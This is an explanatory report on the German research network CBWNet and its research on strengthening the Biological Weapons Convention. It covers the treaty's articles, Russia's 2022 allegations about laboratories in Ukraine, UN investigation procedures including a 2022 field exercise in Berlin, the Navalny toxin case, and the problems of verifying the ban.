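# CBWNet's work on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention

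## The Convention and the network that studies it

CBWNet is a German research network that studies the international rules against chemical and biological weapons and proposes ways to strengthen them. Political scientists, international lawyers and natural scientists from four institutions have run it since April 2022. Their work on biological weapons focuses on the 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC), which entered into force in 1975 and was the first treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. The ban is complete, but the BWC has no inspectors or treaty organisation, so when one government suspects another of running a secret weapons programme, no international body is responsible for investigating on site.

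### What the Convention requires

Article I bans states parties, meaning the states bound by the Convention, from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring or keeping a biological agent or toxin unless a peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people from it, justifies both the type and the amount. It also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed for the hostile use of such agents. Whether a material is legal depends on what its holder wants it for and on whether the type and amount fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The article contains no list of forbidden agents, and a vaccine laboratory may keep a dangerous pathogen as long as a peaceful purpose accounts for it.

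Because the ban is defined by purpose rather than by a list of agents, it covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1972. This also makes cases harder to judge, because outsiders must infer purpose from quantities, equipment, records and context, whereas an inspector with a list could check for the items on it.

Writers outside the network differ on how well the definition copes with modern biology. *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) concludes that the broad, intent-based definition is resilient and future-proof. Mely Caballero-Anthony, a security scholar in Singapore, writes in *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2025), an essay collection from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), that the present provisions do not fully address synthetic biology or dual-use research (work that can serve peaceful or hostile ends). She adds that without specific guidelines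 the BWC risks becoming ineffective. The first view concerns what the ban covers and the second concerns guidance for applying it, so they conflict less than they seem to. Barry de Vries, a lawyer in CBWNet's Giessen team, accepts both points, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) that the scope is broad enough but that states parties have to keep up with the science to keep the treaty effective.

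None of the articles expressly bans the *use* of biological weapons. De Vries, Burck and Veini explain in *The Biological Weapons Convention at Fifty* that the 1925 Geneva Protocol already prohibited use in war, and the negotiators did not want a parallel prohibition. The Protocol left gaps, though, because states could reserve the right to retaliate in kind, and most read it as binding only in conflicts between its own parties. Later Review Conferences, held about every five years to review the BWC, made clear that any use would violate Article I. De Vries and his co-authors say that this "arguably" closed the gap. The qualifier is fair because the conferences recorded what the parties take the treaty to mean but did not change its text.

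Five further articles matter for what follows.

- Article IV obliges each state party to put the ban into effect at home, through its own laws and other national measures.
- Article V provides for consultation when a problem arises in applying the Convention, if need be at a formal meeting. States have called such a meeting only twice, Cuba in 1997 and Russia in 2022, according to the library of UN Geneva.
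- Article VI lets a state party complain to the UN Security Council that another has breached the Convention. Russia used it in 2022 over laboratories in Ukraine.
- Article VII commits states parties to assist a fellow party that a breach has exposed to danger.
- Article X commits them to cooperate in the peaceful uses of biology, and to apply the Convention in a way that does not impede legitimate research.

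States parties take decisions by consensus, so one government can block a measure that all the others want. Russia did so on the last evening of a session of the Working Group, which the 2022 Review Conference created to recommend ways of strengthening the BWC. The only permanent staff is the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a secretariat in Geneva within the UN disarmament office. It gives administrative and technical help but has no power to investigate. The 2022 Review Conference enlarged it from three posts to four.

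Those four people serve 190 states parties, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). That count includes Comoros and Kiribati, which acceded in 2025. The two Giessen articles give 189. Egypt, Haiti, Somalia and Syria have signed the Convention but not ratified it.

Diplomats often conflate compliance, verification and transparency. Compliance is whether a state's conduct agrees with its obligations under the Convention. Verification is an agreed process of gathering and assessing information to judge compliance. Transparency is a state's openness about its relevant activities, whether or not anyone assesses what it discloses. The BWC provides some transparency, through yearly reports known as confidence-building measures, but no verification.

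The BWC is usually compared with the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997. The CWC adopts the BWC's general purpose criterion and adds what the older treaty lacks: compulsory declarations, on-site inspections and a standing body to carry them out, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. IFSH's *25 Jahre Chemiewaffenübereinkommen* (2022), the press release for CBWNet's launch, notes that the OPCW has verified the destruction of almost all declared chemical weapons, but also reports more than 300 documented chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war. Inspections therefore do not guarantee compliance, but they make it possible to establish what happened, and the BWC has no equivalent for a suspected biological weapons programme.

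### Partners, people and money

CBWNet's full title is "The CBW network for a comprehensive reinforcement of norms against chemical and biological weapons". *The CBW network for a comprehensive reinforcement of norms*, from the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg (IFSH), lists four partners: IFSH, which leads the consortium; the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF); the chair for public and international law at the University of Giessen; and the Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker Centre for Science and Peace Research (ZNF), also at the University of Hamburg.

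Alexander Kelle, a political scientist in IFSH's Berlin office, heads CBWNet. His IFSH profile, *Dr. Alexander Kelle*, lists six years as a policy officer at the OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons. Una Jakob runs the Frankfurt part, a project on "Compliance and Enforcement", according to PRIF's profile *Dr Una Jakob*. Thilo Marauhn is the principal investigator in Giessen, where de Vries also works. Gunnar Jeremias, a political scientist who specialises in biological risks, manages the ZNF's part.

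The German federal research ministry funded CBWNet's first four years, from April 2022 to March 2026, with just under €3 million. About €864,000 of that went to IFSH and, according to the university, roughly €740,000 went to the University of Hamburg. The ministry has approved follow-up funding from April 2026 to 2028.

The partners had applied for money to study negotiations, institutions and new technologies. Then Russia invaded Ukraine and began to claim that laboratories there were doing weapons research with American support. Jeremias said in Universität Hamburg's *Negotiations, new technology, fake news* (2022) that the team would now study disinformation as well.

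CBWNet's work appears in several places, including its own series of working papers, which IFSH publishes. In number 5 of the series, Krin and Jeremias (2023) discuss the possible risks and benefits of artificial intelligence for the biological and chemical weapons conventions. Jeremias (2024) returned to the topic in *Artificial Intelligence Possible Risks and Benefits for BWC and CWC*, a set of slides for a congress in Ankara, and asked which norms are at issue.

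Other texts are only partly the network's work. *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler 2024), a PRIF report, draws on CBWNet research and on a separate project that the Foreign Office funded at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute. The two articles from Giessen appeared on outside law blogs, Opinio Juris and the Lieber Institute's Articles of War, and the second carries a note that its views are the author's own. CBWNet was also a partner in the 2025 Next Generation for Biosecurity Competition of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. Younger researchers wrote papers for the competition, such as *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), which presents only its authors' views.

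### Taking a treaty apart into norms

CBWNet's researchers treat each treaty as a set of norms, by which they mean shared rules of conduct, and examine how states dispute them. Such a dispute, called norm contestation, is open disagreement over what a norm means, how it applies or whether it still binds. For each norm, the researchers ask, in order, who contests it and how, what effect the dispute has on it, and what states could do to strengthen it if the dispute has weakened it or might do so.

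The approach is older than the network. *Die Regime zur Kontrolle nuklearer, biologischer und chemischer Waffen*, a 2008 article by Becker (now Una Jakob), Müller and Seidler-Diekmann, describes an international regime as having four layers. The top layer consists of broad principles, and the next consists of norms, which are general commands and prohibitions. Kelle's *Prohibiting Chemical and Biological Weapons* (2014) likewise treats the two conventions as sets of obligations.

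CBWNet examines the Convention's norms separately because some face more pressure than others, and a general statement that "the BWC is under pressure" doesn't show where to start repairs. At the launch in 2022, the Hamburg researchers observed that no party openly questioned the prohibition itself, but that problems were growing over definitions and limits, and over monitoring and implementation.

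De Vries and his co-authors describe a persistent disagreement over how much cooperation Article X requires. Many states in the Global South call on countries with more developed biotechnology industries to share more, so that every nation benefits from peaceful uses. The duty to cooperate can conflict with another norm, Article III's prohibition on transferring biological weapons to anyone. If a government refuses to export laboratory equipment, it can describe the refusal as prevention, while the government that wanted to buy the equipment can call the refusal a failure to cooperate.

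Kelle has traced this disagreement in detail for the chemical treaty. IFSH's *Working Paper on Norm Contestation in the CW Prohibition Regime* summarises his finding that, across successive CWC Review Conferences, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, pressed for stronger cooperation, while developed countries prioritised non-proliferation and export controls. He expects the conflicting readings to last for the foreseeable future. If the same is true of the BWC, better drafting alone will not settle what Article X means. A standing procedure for requesting and offering help might do more, because states could use it without first agreeing on how far the duty extends. The Working Group has been negotiating such a mechanism.

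The partners divide the questions among themselves to some extent. PRIF's *Research Group Biological and Chemical Weapons Control* investigates, among other things, how violations, unproven allegations and disinformation campaigns affect the norms, and the political, legal and technological means of enforcing them. The lawyers in Giessen have looked more at how different kinds of rules support each other. Their call for papers for a 2023 conference, the University of Giessen's *Chemical and Biological Weapons*, invited papers on how binding law interacts with softer instruments such as professional codes of conduct, and on how international, regional, national and sub-state rules interact. A book of the same title followed, on the links between international, domestic and professional norms (de Vries 2026, in *Chemical and Biological Weapons*).

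### What the Giessen lawyers think the Convention has achieved

In their anniversary article, de Vries and colleagues call the BWC's legacy mixed. They credit it with near-universal membership and a taboo against biological weapons that is firmly rooted in international law. No state party has openly withdrawn. Even amid disinformation campaigns, they write, no state party contests the taboo itself. Russia's accusations against Ukraine indirectly support this, since accusing a rival of breaking a rule makes sense only if the rule still matters.

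All of this is evidence of what governments say, and much less of what they do in private. De Vries himself notes in his Lieber Institute article that a few states are still suspected of having biological weapons programmes. A study of contestation will pick up a state that disputes a norm in public, but it can easily miss one that praises the norm and secretly breaks it, which is the kind an inspectorate is meant to find.

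The three lawyers therefore put the lack of verification first among the Convention's defects. States need not declare their biological facilities or open them to on-site inspection. Negotiators tried to add both requirements in a protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001. That leaves only the exchange of voluntary reports and, for serious accusations, a politicised procedure in the Security Council. The lawyers argue that this leaves room for misuse, because false allegations do not lead to independent fact-finding. A falsely accused state also has no impartial body that can clear it.

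The UNODA collection's editors share this diagnosis. They list the lack of a verification system first among the treaty's limitations, followed by uneven national implementation and the difficulty of keeping pace with science.

The Giessen team has since published a longer stocktaking, de Vries, Burck and Veini (2026), in *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, a collection of chapters by scholars and practitioners. Another anniversary book has the same title, and Kelle contributed a chapter on toxin weapons to it with Malcolm Dando and Michael Crowley. *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50*, the University of Giessen's call for chapters for its own volume, praised the BWC as a "massive diplomatic achievement" and presented the CWC as a treaty whose drafters had learned from what the BWC left out. It also described the BWC as standing "at a precipice" and cited Russia's complaint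 to the Security Council, the first under Article VI, as a sign of how open that procedure is to misuse.

The finished book ranges from British public resistance to biological weapons in the 1960s to the future of Article X. One chapter places Article V between a compliance mechanism and a dispute settlement agreement. The distinction matters in practice because a compliance mechanism ought to establish whether a state has broken the rules, while a dispute can be settled as soon as the two sides stop arguing.

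## How alleged breaches are raised and investigated

A government that suspects a breach of the BWC can seek consultation under Article V or file a complaint under Article VI. A third procedure, the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism (UNSGM), has no formal link to the Convention. It covers only the suspected *use* of chemical or biological weapons, so nobody can invoke it over a secret laboratory. In their 2024 PRIF report, Jakob and colleagues explain how the three procedures work and where each can stall.

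| | Article V consultation | Article VI complaint | UNSGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Any state party | Any state party | Any UN member state |
| What it covers | Any problem in applying the Convention | A suspected breach of the Convention | Suspected use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons |
| Who decides | The states parties at the meeting, by consensus | The Security Council | The Secretary-General |
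| What evidence it can gather | Papers and statements that states bring | The complainant's evidence, plus the findings of an investigation if the Council orders one | Samples, interviews and laboratory analyses |
| Where it can stop | Any participant, including the accused, can withhold consent | Too few votes, or a veto by a permanent member | The state that controls the site can refuse access |

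Article V says little about how to consult, so the Review Conferences of 1986 and 1991 worked out a procedure for a formal meeting. A state party requests the meeting, presents its case and hears the reply, and the other parties comment. The procedure does not include an on-site investigation. Cuba's 1997 meeting, about a plant pest that it accused the United States of spreading, and Russia's 2022 meeting both ended without a definitive conclusion. Jakob and her co-authors consider this unsurprising, because a finding would have required both the accuser and the accused to agree.

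Under Article VI, a state party can lodge a complaint with the Security Council, which may order an investigation. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025) points out that no mechanism exists for the Council to act on a complaint. Before investigating, the Council would have to find inspectors and agree on their methods. If the complaint alleged that biological weapons had been used, the Council could use the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism (UNSGM), as Review Conferences from 2006 onwards invited it to do. For a complaint about laboratories, it would have to set up a new process.

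### Russia's accusations in 2022

Russia accused the United States of backing weapons research in Ukrainian laboratories, relying partly on documents it claimed to have recovered there. *The BTWC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation*, a study by the disarmament scholar Jean Pascal Zanders, traces the campaign's growth. Between March and the end of May 2022, Russian officials took the matter to the Security Council three times, with a dossier that eventually exceeded 300 pages. The presidents of China and Russia had already voiced concern about American compliance in a joint statement on 4 February, before the invasion, according to the chronology in *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022).

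Several researchers who were about to start work in CBWNet responded to the allegations about Ukraine within weeks. On 22 March 2022, days before the network's funding began, Jakob, Jeremias, Kelle, Marauhn, de Vries and three colleagues published an explanatory paper for general readers, IFSH's *Bioweapons in Ukraine?*. They asked whether such allegations were new, which Ukrainian facilities worked with dangerous pathogens and chemical agents, how other states were reacting, and which instruments could clarify the matter. The paper is an informed judgement on public claims and cannot replace an investigation, because the researchers did not inspect anything themselves.

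The German broadcaster DW reported that the experts saw stoking public fear as the main aim of the allegations. Jeremias told it that the United States and Germany did support laboratories in Ukraine, and he pointed to the openness of the research there. (DW's English text has him calling them "bioweapons labs", which is almost certainly a translation slip, since it would concede the Russian charge.)

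The paper was also meant to explain why it matters to oppose unfounded allegations. Jakob returned to this question in the 2024 report, where she and her co-authors write that a false charge does not automatically damage the norm against biological weapons, but can raise doubts about whether the accused state and the accuser respect it.

On 29 June, Russia requested a formal consultative meeting under Article V, and the states parties met in September. Zanders wrote in *Russia's apoplexy over biological research*, on his blog The Trench, that they reached no consensus on whether the charge had merit, but that a large majority of those taking part rejected it. Jez Littlewood and Filippa Lentzos found in *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that by the end of the meeting no other state had formally accused Ukraine or the United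 States, and eight had given Russia limited support.

Russia then lodged its Article VI complaint in October, with a draft resolution to set up a commission to investigate. According to UNODA's yearbook, the Security Council took up the draft in November and did not adopt it. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

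That left nobody to establish the facts. According to a news digest from IDSA (2025), an Indian defence think tank, a UN official said during the Council's debates that October that the UN had seen no evidence of such weapons programmes and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. Because the UN could not investigate, its not having seen evidence is only limited proof that no such programmes existed.

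### Did the procedures fail?

The episode can be read as a failure of the procedures because they could neither confirm nor dismiss the charge. The Lieber Institute's legal analysis *Russia's Allegations of U.S. Biological Warfare in Ukraine* (December 2022) points to well-known deficiencies in how the Convention handles compliance and enforcement, and raises questions about its value as a legal instrument.

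The record supports this reading on the facts. Neither article led to an international inspection of the laboratories. The September meeting would probably have ended the same way if the charge had been true, because a guilty government would hardly have joined a consensus against itself. That the meeting reached no finding is therefore not evidence either way about what happened in the laboratories.

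On another reading, states used the procedures to reaffirm the ban. Zanders leans this way, arguing that Russia failed in its aims and examining how the Convention held up against the campaign. Good evidence supports the political part of this reading. Russia had to make its case in front of the other parties, most of them rejected it, and none joined Russia as an accuser.

A government might reject an accusation against the United States out of loyalty to an ally, or because it found the dossier weak, without reaffirming the ban. The ten elected members of the Council abstained. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a two-part article from Georgetown University, gives a less flattering account of the new interest in the treaty. It says that diplomats had long given the treaty low priority, and that in 2022 it became one of the "release valves" for tension between Moscow and Washington.

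The first reading is stronger, though the second explains why the damage was limited. Other governments could isolate Russia without an investigation because they found its case unconvincing. A well-founded allegation against a country with more allies would go through the same procedures, and there is no reason to expect a clearer answer.

### The Secretary-General's Mechanism

Under the UNSGM, the UN can send a team to the site of an alleged attack. A member state with credible information about the attack may request an investigation. The Secretary-General weighs the evidence, with help from expert consultants if needed, and should announce a decision within 24 hours. The guidelines allow few grounds for refusal, such as insufficient evidence or danger to the team. The Security Council has no formal role, although the Secretary-General may consult its members.

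The team should leave within 48 hours of the decision, once the UN has negotiated access with the state where the incident took place. On site, the team takes environmental and medical samples and interviews witnesses and possible victims. Two laboratories analyse the samples, and a third can analyse them if the first two disagree. The Secretary-General passes the results to all UN members. Whether the team also tries to identify who was responsible depends on its mandate for that mission.

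How much a team can find out depends heavily on access. In 1981 and 1982, the UN investigated American charges of chemical and toxin attacks in South-East Asia and Afghanistan. The accused governments would not cooperate, and the experts reached no definite conclusion. Later in the decade, investigators in Iran confirmed repeated chemical attacks. The General Assembly made the investigation mechanism permanent in 1987.

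States have since activated the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism three times. An investigation in Mozambique in 1992 was inconclusive. That same year, Armenia requested an investigation to clear itself of the charge that it had used chemical weapons against Azerbaijan, and the team found no evidence of use. Ukraine could not have cleared itself this way in 2022, because it was accused over laboratories, not an attack. In Syria in 2013, a team confirmed the use of chemical weapons in four of the seven cases it examined, but took five months to do so.

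No state has ever activated the mechanism over a biological weapon, and such a case would be harder to investigate than a chemical one. A chemical investigation has to confirm whether a chemical agent is present at the site, but bacteria, viruses and toxins occur in nature, so finding one does not show that anybody released it on purpose. Investigators would have to ask whether the place, season and people affected fit a natural outbreak, and whether the source might have been a laboratory accident.

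The UN relies on a roster of people and laboratories nominated by governments for this work, as it has no standing inspectorate. In November 2024 the roster comprised about 640 experts available for missions, 129 expert consultants and 92 laboratories. Western states had nominated 47 of the laboratories, and states in Latin America and the Caribbean only one. Jakob and her co-authors see this imbalance as a political problem, since governments will accept a finding more readily if people from their own region helped to reach it. They also call for more specialists in interviewing, communication and media analysis.

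Most of their recommendations are practical. They want governments to provide steady funding and nominate more experts from regions with few on the roster. They want UNODA, which administers the mechanism, to plan for missions that run alongside police or public health inquiries into the same outbreak. They also urge governments to protect the Secretary-General's independence, an argument directed mainly against Russia.

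Each year from 2020 to 2022, Russia asked the General Assembly's First Committee to call for a review of the guidelines, which it considered out of date. It lost by 67 votes to 31 in 2020 and by similar margins in the next two years, with many abstentions. The first draft also said that states should deal with alleged biological weapons use only within the BWC framework, which would have sent allegations to the Security Council, where permanent members have a veto. Even Iran, which supported the draft as a whole, voted against that paragraph. In 2021 and 2022, Russia suggested instead that a group of government experts write procedures for investigations under Article VI.

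Jakob and her co-authors reject this as well, because a parallel mechanism would introduce different standards and involve the Security Council in investigating alleged use. Their objection is convincing for alleged use, where a working procedure already exists, but weaker for suspected weapons programmes, which the UNSGM cannot investigate. Whatever Russia's motives for saying so, Article VI does lack rules for investigations, though better rules would not remove the veto.

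Like Russia, some non-aligned states are reluctant to tie the UNSGM more closely to the Convention, and they have long played down the mechanism's role. According to the report, this is presumably because they want a comprehensive and legally binding agreement and see a stronger UNSGM as working against it.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative has identified a further gap, where an outbreak looks odd but there isn't enough evidence of an attack to justify a UNSGM mission. Its proposed Joint Assessment Mechanism would have a lower threshold for sending a team and would do so in such cases. Jakob and her co-authors agree that the gap exists but think the proposal's political, financial and technical feasibility needs more discussion.

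### A rehearsal in Berlin

Jakob also co-wrote the 2025 study by Brackmann and colleagues, which assesses whether the UNSGM is ready for a biological case. They base this on an exercise that Germany hosted in two parts, a virtual planning exercise in September 2020 and ten days in the field in Berlin in September 2022. UNODA picked 19 experts from 16 countries who had all taken its basic training course. In the scenario, plague had broken out in a fictional country, mainly among refugees. The government suspected a hostile neighbour and asked the Secretary-General to investigate.

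During the exercise, the team had to get through difficult border crossings, negotiate with its hosts, work through interpreters and cope with the press while it collected samples and testimony. At the end, its leader presented an interim report to actors playing officials. Ten observers coordinated by the Swedish Defence Research Agency evaluated the team's performance.

The study concludes that the mechanism is operationally ready and that the training has worked. Its authors also list a good many weaknesses:

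- The team needed better planning, a clearer chain of command and more familiarity with its equipment. The UNSGM has no agreed equipment list, so someone has to procure specialised items before each mission.
- It had to be clearer about which sites and samples came first, and about how to record them.
- Interviewing needed specialised training.
- Participants did not have a clear enough picture of what the UN's internal task force would do for them.
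- Individual members needed preparation for hostile attention on social media.

Organisers responded to some of these problems by creating courses on sampling, investigative interviewing and the shipping of infectious material. UNODA and VERTIC, a non-profit that specialises in verification, developed a package to prepare experts for deployment. The authors recommend holding large field exercises more often than every eight years, the gap between the first two. Governments fund all of the training and exercises voluntarily, so both depend on their continued support. The courses have continued, and UNODA's newsletter *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026) lists courses on field safety and the transport of infectious substances in May 2026 and basic training in July.

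The exercise gives only limited support for the word "ready". As the study discloses, everyone who wrote it helped to organise or evaluate the exercise. The small team had already done the training, while many of the more than 600 experts on the roster have not. The field phase came two years after the planning phase, so it could hardly test whether a team can leave within 48 hours. Most importantly, the fictional government had asked for the investigation, so the exercise tested friction with a willing host but not what happens when a host has something to hide.

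Participants in a workshop held by the Stimson Center, an American think tank, in December 2025 started from the opposite assumption. The center's *Report of a Workshop on Preparing for Biological Weapons Investigations* says planners should expect any future UNSGM mission to work in a "non-permissive" environment, where access, security and information cannot be taken for granted. The Berlin exercise is good evidence that trained people can do the work once they are on site, but it provides much less evidence about whether they will get there.

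### Toxins and the Navalny case

Toxins are poisons that living organisms produce, and both the BWC and the CWC cover them. The BWC names them and bans them as weapons even when they are synthesized in a laboratory. The CWC treats them as toxic chemicals. An accuser can therefore raise an alleged breach involving a toxin under either treaty, a choice that does not exist for a bacterium or a virus.

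At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands said they were confident that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition politician who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with a lethal toxin. Russia's prison service had attributed his death to natural causes. The five governments called the poisoning a breach of both the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention, but took the matter only to the OPCW. In *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (Lieber Institute, 2026), de Vries asks why they did not also raise it under the BWC.

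He answers that the chemical treaty has a working compliance system and the BWC does not. Russia could refuse consensus in an Article V meeting and veto a resolution in the Security Council. The UNSGM would not have helped much either, because its team would have needed Russia's permission to enter the country. Jakob and her co-authors also expect the OPCW to lead in toxin cases involving members of the chemical treaty.

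A state can demand that the OPCW carry out a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected violator. It can also request assistance, and the Director-General can then investigate the alleged use of chemical weapons. In Syria, the OPCW relied instead on special missions under the Director-General's general authority. The five governments did not mention any of these procedures in their statement, and when de Vries wrote in March 2026 it was still unclear which, if any, they meant to use.

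De Vries argues that states can pursue the case at the OPCW without Russia's direct influence. That is true of the decision to investigate, but less so of the investigation itself, since any inspection inside Russia would depend on Russian cooperation. Russia is legally obliged to cooperate, but Syria had the same duty and did not always comply. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, unlike the BWC, a refusal can have consequences within the treaty. If the OPCW's Executive Council recommends it, the conference of all member states can restrict or suspend a member's rights, and in extreme cases it can recommend collective measures.

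Before this case, some specialists feared that toxins would be neglected because both treaties cover them. The Arms Control Association's *Lost in the Gap*, written before the CWC's 2023 review conference, quotes the late chemical weapons scholar Julian Perry Robinson, who warned that people working on each treaty could leave toxins to those working on the other, turning the overlap into "a gulf into which things disappear".

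In the Navalny case the overlap helped because the accusers could turn to the OPCW, which can investigate a poisoning after it has happened. Robinson's warning still applies to routine checks made before any accusation. The CWC's annexes list few toxins, so most fall outside its regular declarations and inspections, especially when a state makes only small quantities. The BWC has no inspections.

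## What verification and confidence-building measures can show

Inspectors from the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civilian nuclear programmes, spend much of their time checking whether the amounts of listed chemicals or uranium that states declare add up. Revill (2023) warns in *Verifying the BWC*, a primer from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), that this method does not carry over to biology.

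### Why the ban is hard to verify

Organisms multiply, so even a small sample can matter, and a correct inventory can be out of date within days. Vaccine makers and weapons makers can use much of the same equipment, materials and knowledge, and as the Dutch delegation remarked in 1992, nobody expects to find a building with "biological weapons" on the sign. An inspector who finds a dangerous pathogen in a freezer therefore still has to ask what it is for.

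There are also many laboratories to monitor. Revill cites a 2023 count of 51 operating at the highest level of containment, with 18 more planned or under construction. About half of the working ones are smaller than a tennis court. Zakaria and Naik (2025) argue that watching only these would not be enough, because a threat could also come from less protected laboratories or from a network of small ones. They make this point in *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a paper for the International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies.

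Matthew Shearer of Johns Hopkins University argues in the UNIDIR collection *The Focus and Function of BWC Verification* (Lele, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024) that there is too much biology going on for anyone to assess all of it. He concludes that verification should establish whether states carry out their treaty obligations. Deciding whether a particular activity is legal would be a separate, narrower task.

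### How the protocol talks ended

In 1992 and 1993, a group of government experts known as VEREX examined 21 possible verification measures, from reading scientific publications to interviewing laboratory staff. It found that no single measure would be enough, but that some of them in combination could strengthen the Convention. A special conference in 1994 then set up the Ad Hoc Group, which negotiated a legally binding protocol. Negotiators had in mind an organisation of about 250 people that would carry out about 100 visits and inspections a year, at an annual cost of $30 million.

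In the summer of 2001 the United States announced that it saw no value in continuing the negotiations. It objected that the planned inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would put its biodefence work and its companies' secrets at risk. That December it tried to end the group's mandate. The draft was in trouble anyway. According to The Trench's *Aiming for a future verification system for the BTWC*, a 2024 talk by Zanders, it still contained a great many bracketed passages on which the negotiators disagreed.

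Supporters of a protocol answer the first objection by asking how much certainty a treaty needs. Zanders distinguishes three standards of verification. "Certain" would leave no doubt, "effective" would give enough warning for other states to react, and "adequate" would tolerate some uncertainty where a violation is unlikely to pose a serious threat. The American objection is very strong against the first standard and weaker against the other two, because a government might drop a weapons programme if it faced a fair chance of exposure. It is hard to say how large that chance would have been under the 2001 draft, since nobody tried it.

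The supporters have better evidence on business secrets. Revill notes that other disarmament bodies have experience of protecting confidential information. The OPCW's 2023 budget covered 162 inspections of chemical facilities. Britain and Brazil reported on a joint practice visit in 1996, during the talks. Amy Smithson, an American weapons specialist, wrote in the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011) that people should critically examine official claims that inspections are futile and cause secrets to be lost, especially when officials have a stake in the outcome.

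The Ad Hoc Group's mandate is still legally open, so some states parties may insist on resuming the old negotiation before they agree to a new one.

### A vaccine plant as an example

A government might declare that all work at a vaccine plant with an on-site high-containment laboratory is peaceful. Outsiders could draw on four kinds of information to assess that claim.

| Source | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
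|---|---|---|
| Declaration | That the site exists, and what the government says happens there | Whatever the government leaves out or misstates |
| Visit | Whether buildings, equipment and staff match the declaration | Work before and after the visit, and anything in rooms that the hosts keep closed |
| Trade records | Purchases out of proportion to the declared output | Goods made at home, and what the buyer did with imported ones |
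| Laboratory data | Whether production, stocks and access to rooms fit the declared work over time | Work that nobody recorded, and entries that were false from the start |

None of these reveals purpose directly, but together they help because an innocent explanation has to fit all of them. If trade records show that the plant has bought far more equipment than its declared output requires, the company may be expanding. If visitors then find a new production hall, and the plant's records show a large order from a neighbouring country, the question is settled. If there is no hall and the manager cannot say where the equipment went, suspicion grows but remains unproven.

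A second source can reduce false alarms, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose one of 1,000 such plants is making weapons. A first check catches it but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, or about 50. A second check with the same error rate would leave only two or three of those 50 under suspicion. This works only if the two checks fail for different reasons. If both rely on the plant's own records, a clerical error could make both flag a legitimate plant, and a false entry could hide weapons work from both. Customs data from the exporting country help because the suspected government does not compile them. Nobody knows the real error rates, and it is optimistic to assume that a check would always catch the weapons plant.

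Revill also considers a government's wider conduct, using a list of signs adapted from a 2013 British paper. Prompt answers to questions under Article V and an open publication policy at biodefence laboratories count in a state's favour, while secret purchases of dual-use equipment and repeated refusals to explain count against it. Most of these signs mean little alone, and even together they will often fall short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. States parties would then have to make a political judgement.

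### The Hamburg group's research

Jeremias has worked on two of the four sources in the table. In a 2006 article in the Nonproliferation Review, he and Jan van Aken proposed a worldwide system for monitoring exports and imports of dual-use biological items. They meant it to complement export controls and to guide consultation or verification. That limit is sensible, because officials can use an odd pattern of purchases to decide where to ask questions, but they would need other evidence to answer them. Customs codes also cover broad classes of goods, so somebody would first have to work out which codes include the relevant equipment.

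Gunnar Jeremias's newer project, VERIBIO, is a junior research group of the University of Hamburg and the city's technical university. He has led it since October 2024, and the federal research ministry funds it separately from CBWNet. According to the University of Hamburg's *VERIBIO*, the team wants to develop a method for checking industrial bioprocesses that gives early warning of weapons work without exposing confidential information. The first test concerns production with bacteria, according to the university's *Dr. Gunnar Jeremias*. The researchers are also interviewing people in industry and developing a verification concept with them.

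If the method works, it would weaken one of the American objections from 2001, because a company could show that its process was legitimate without revealing proprietary details. So far the university has only described a plan, and a demonstration at a cooperative plant would not show whether the method could detect deception.

CBWNet's own text in this area is the working paper by Krin and Jeremias, *Artificial Intelligence: Possible Risks and Benefits for BWC and CWC*. In his Ankara slides of the same title, Jeremias treats AI as an enabling technology that could help both weapons makers and verifiers. Software could search open sources and satellite images for signs of a coming breach, and could help trace the origin of the agent after an attack. He warns that AI systems often fail to detect gaps in their own knowledge. He also thinks that governing AI would overstrain the two conventions,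 and suggests a separate multilateral treaty as a possible solution.

### What states report about themselves

Of the four sources in the example, states parties regularly exchange only the first. They agreed on confidence-building measures (CBMs) in 1986 to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". The yearly forms ask about the following:

- research centres and laboratories
- biodefence programmes
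- unusual outbreaks of disease
- scientific publications
- relevant laws and regulations
- past offensive and defensive programmes
- vaccine production facilities

A state with no changes can tick "nothing new to declare".

Participation in the confidence-building measures has grown from a low base. In 2021, more than half of the states parties took part for the first time, and the total passed 100 in 2023, reaching 104. Only 31 of the 2023 returns are public, according to *BWC confidence-building measures*, a 2024 Johns Hopkins study by Shearer, Potter and colleagues. The other 73 are available only to governments.

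Many states parties report irregularly, which the yearly total does not show. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a SIPRI paper (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), reports that 136 of 189 states parties had submitted at least one return since 2020, but only 60 had done so every year. As of mid-2025, 35 had never submitted one. The paper attributes the gaps more to a lack of staff and continuity than to political resistance. A missing return is therefore poor evidence that a government is hiding something.

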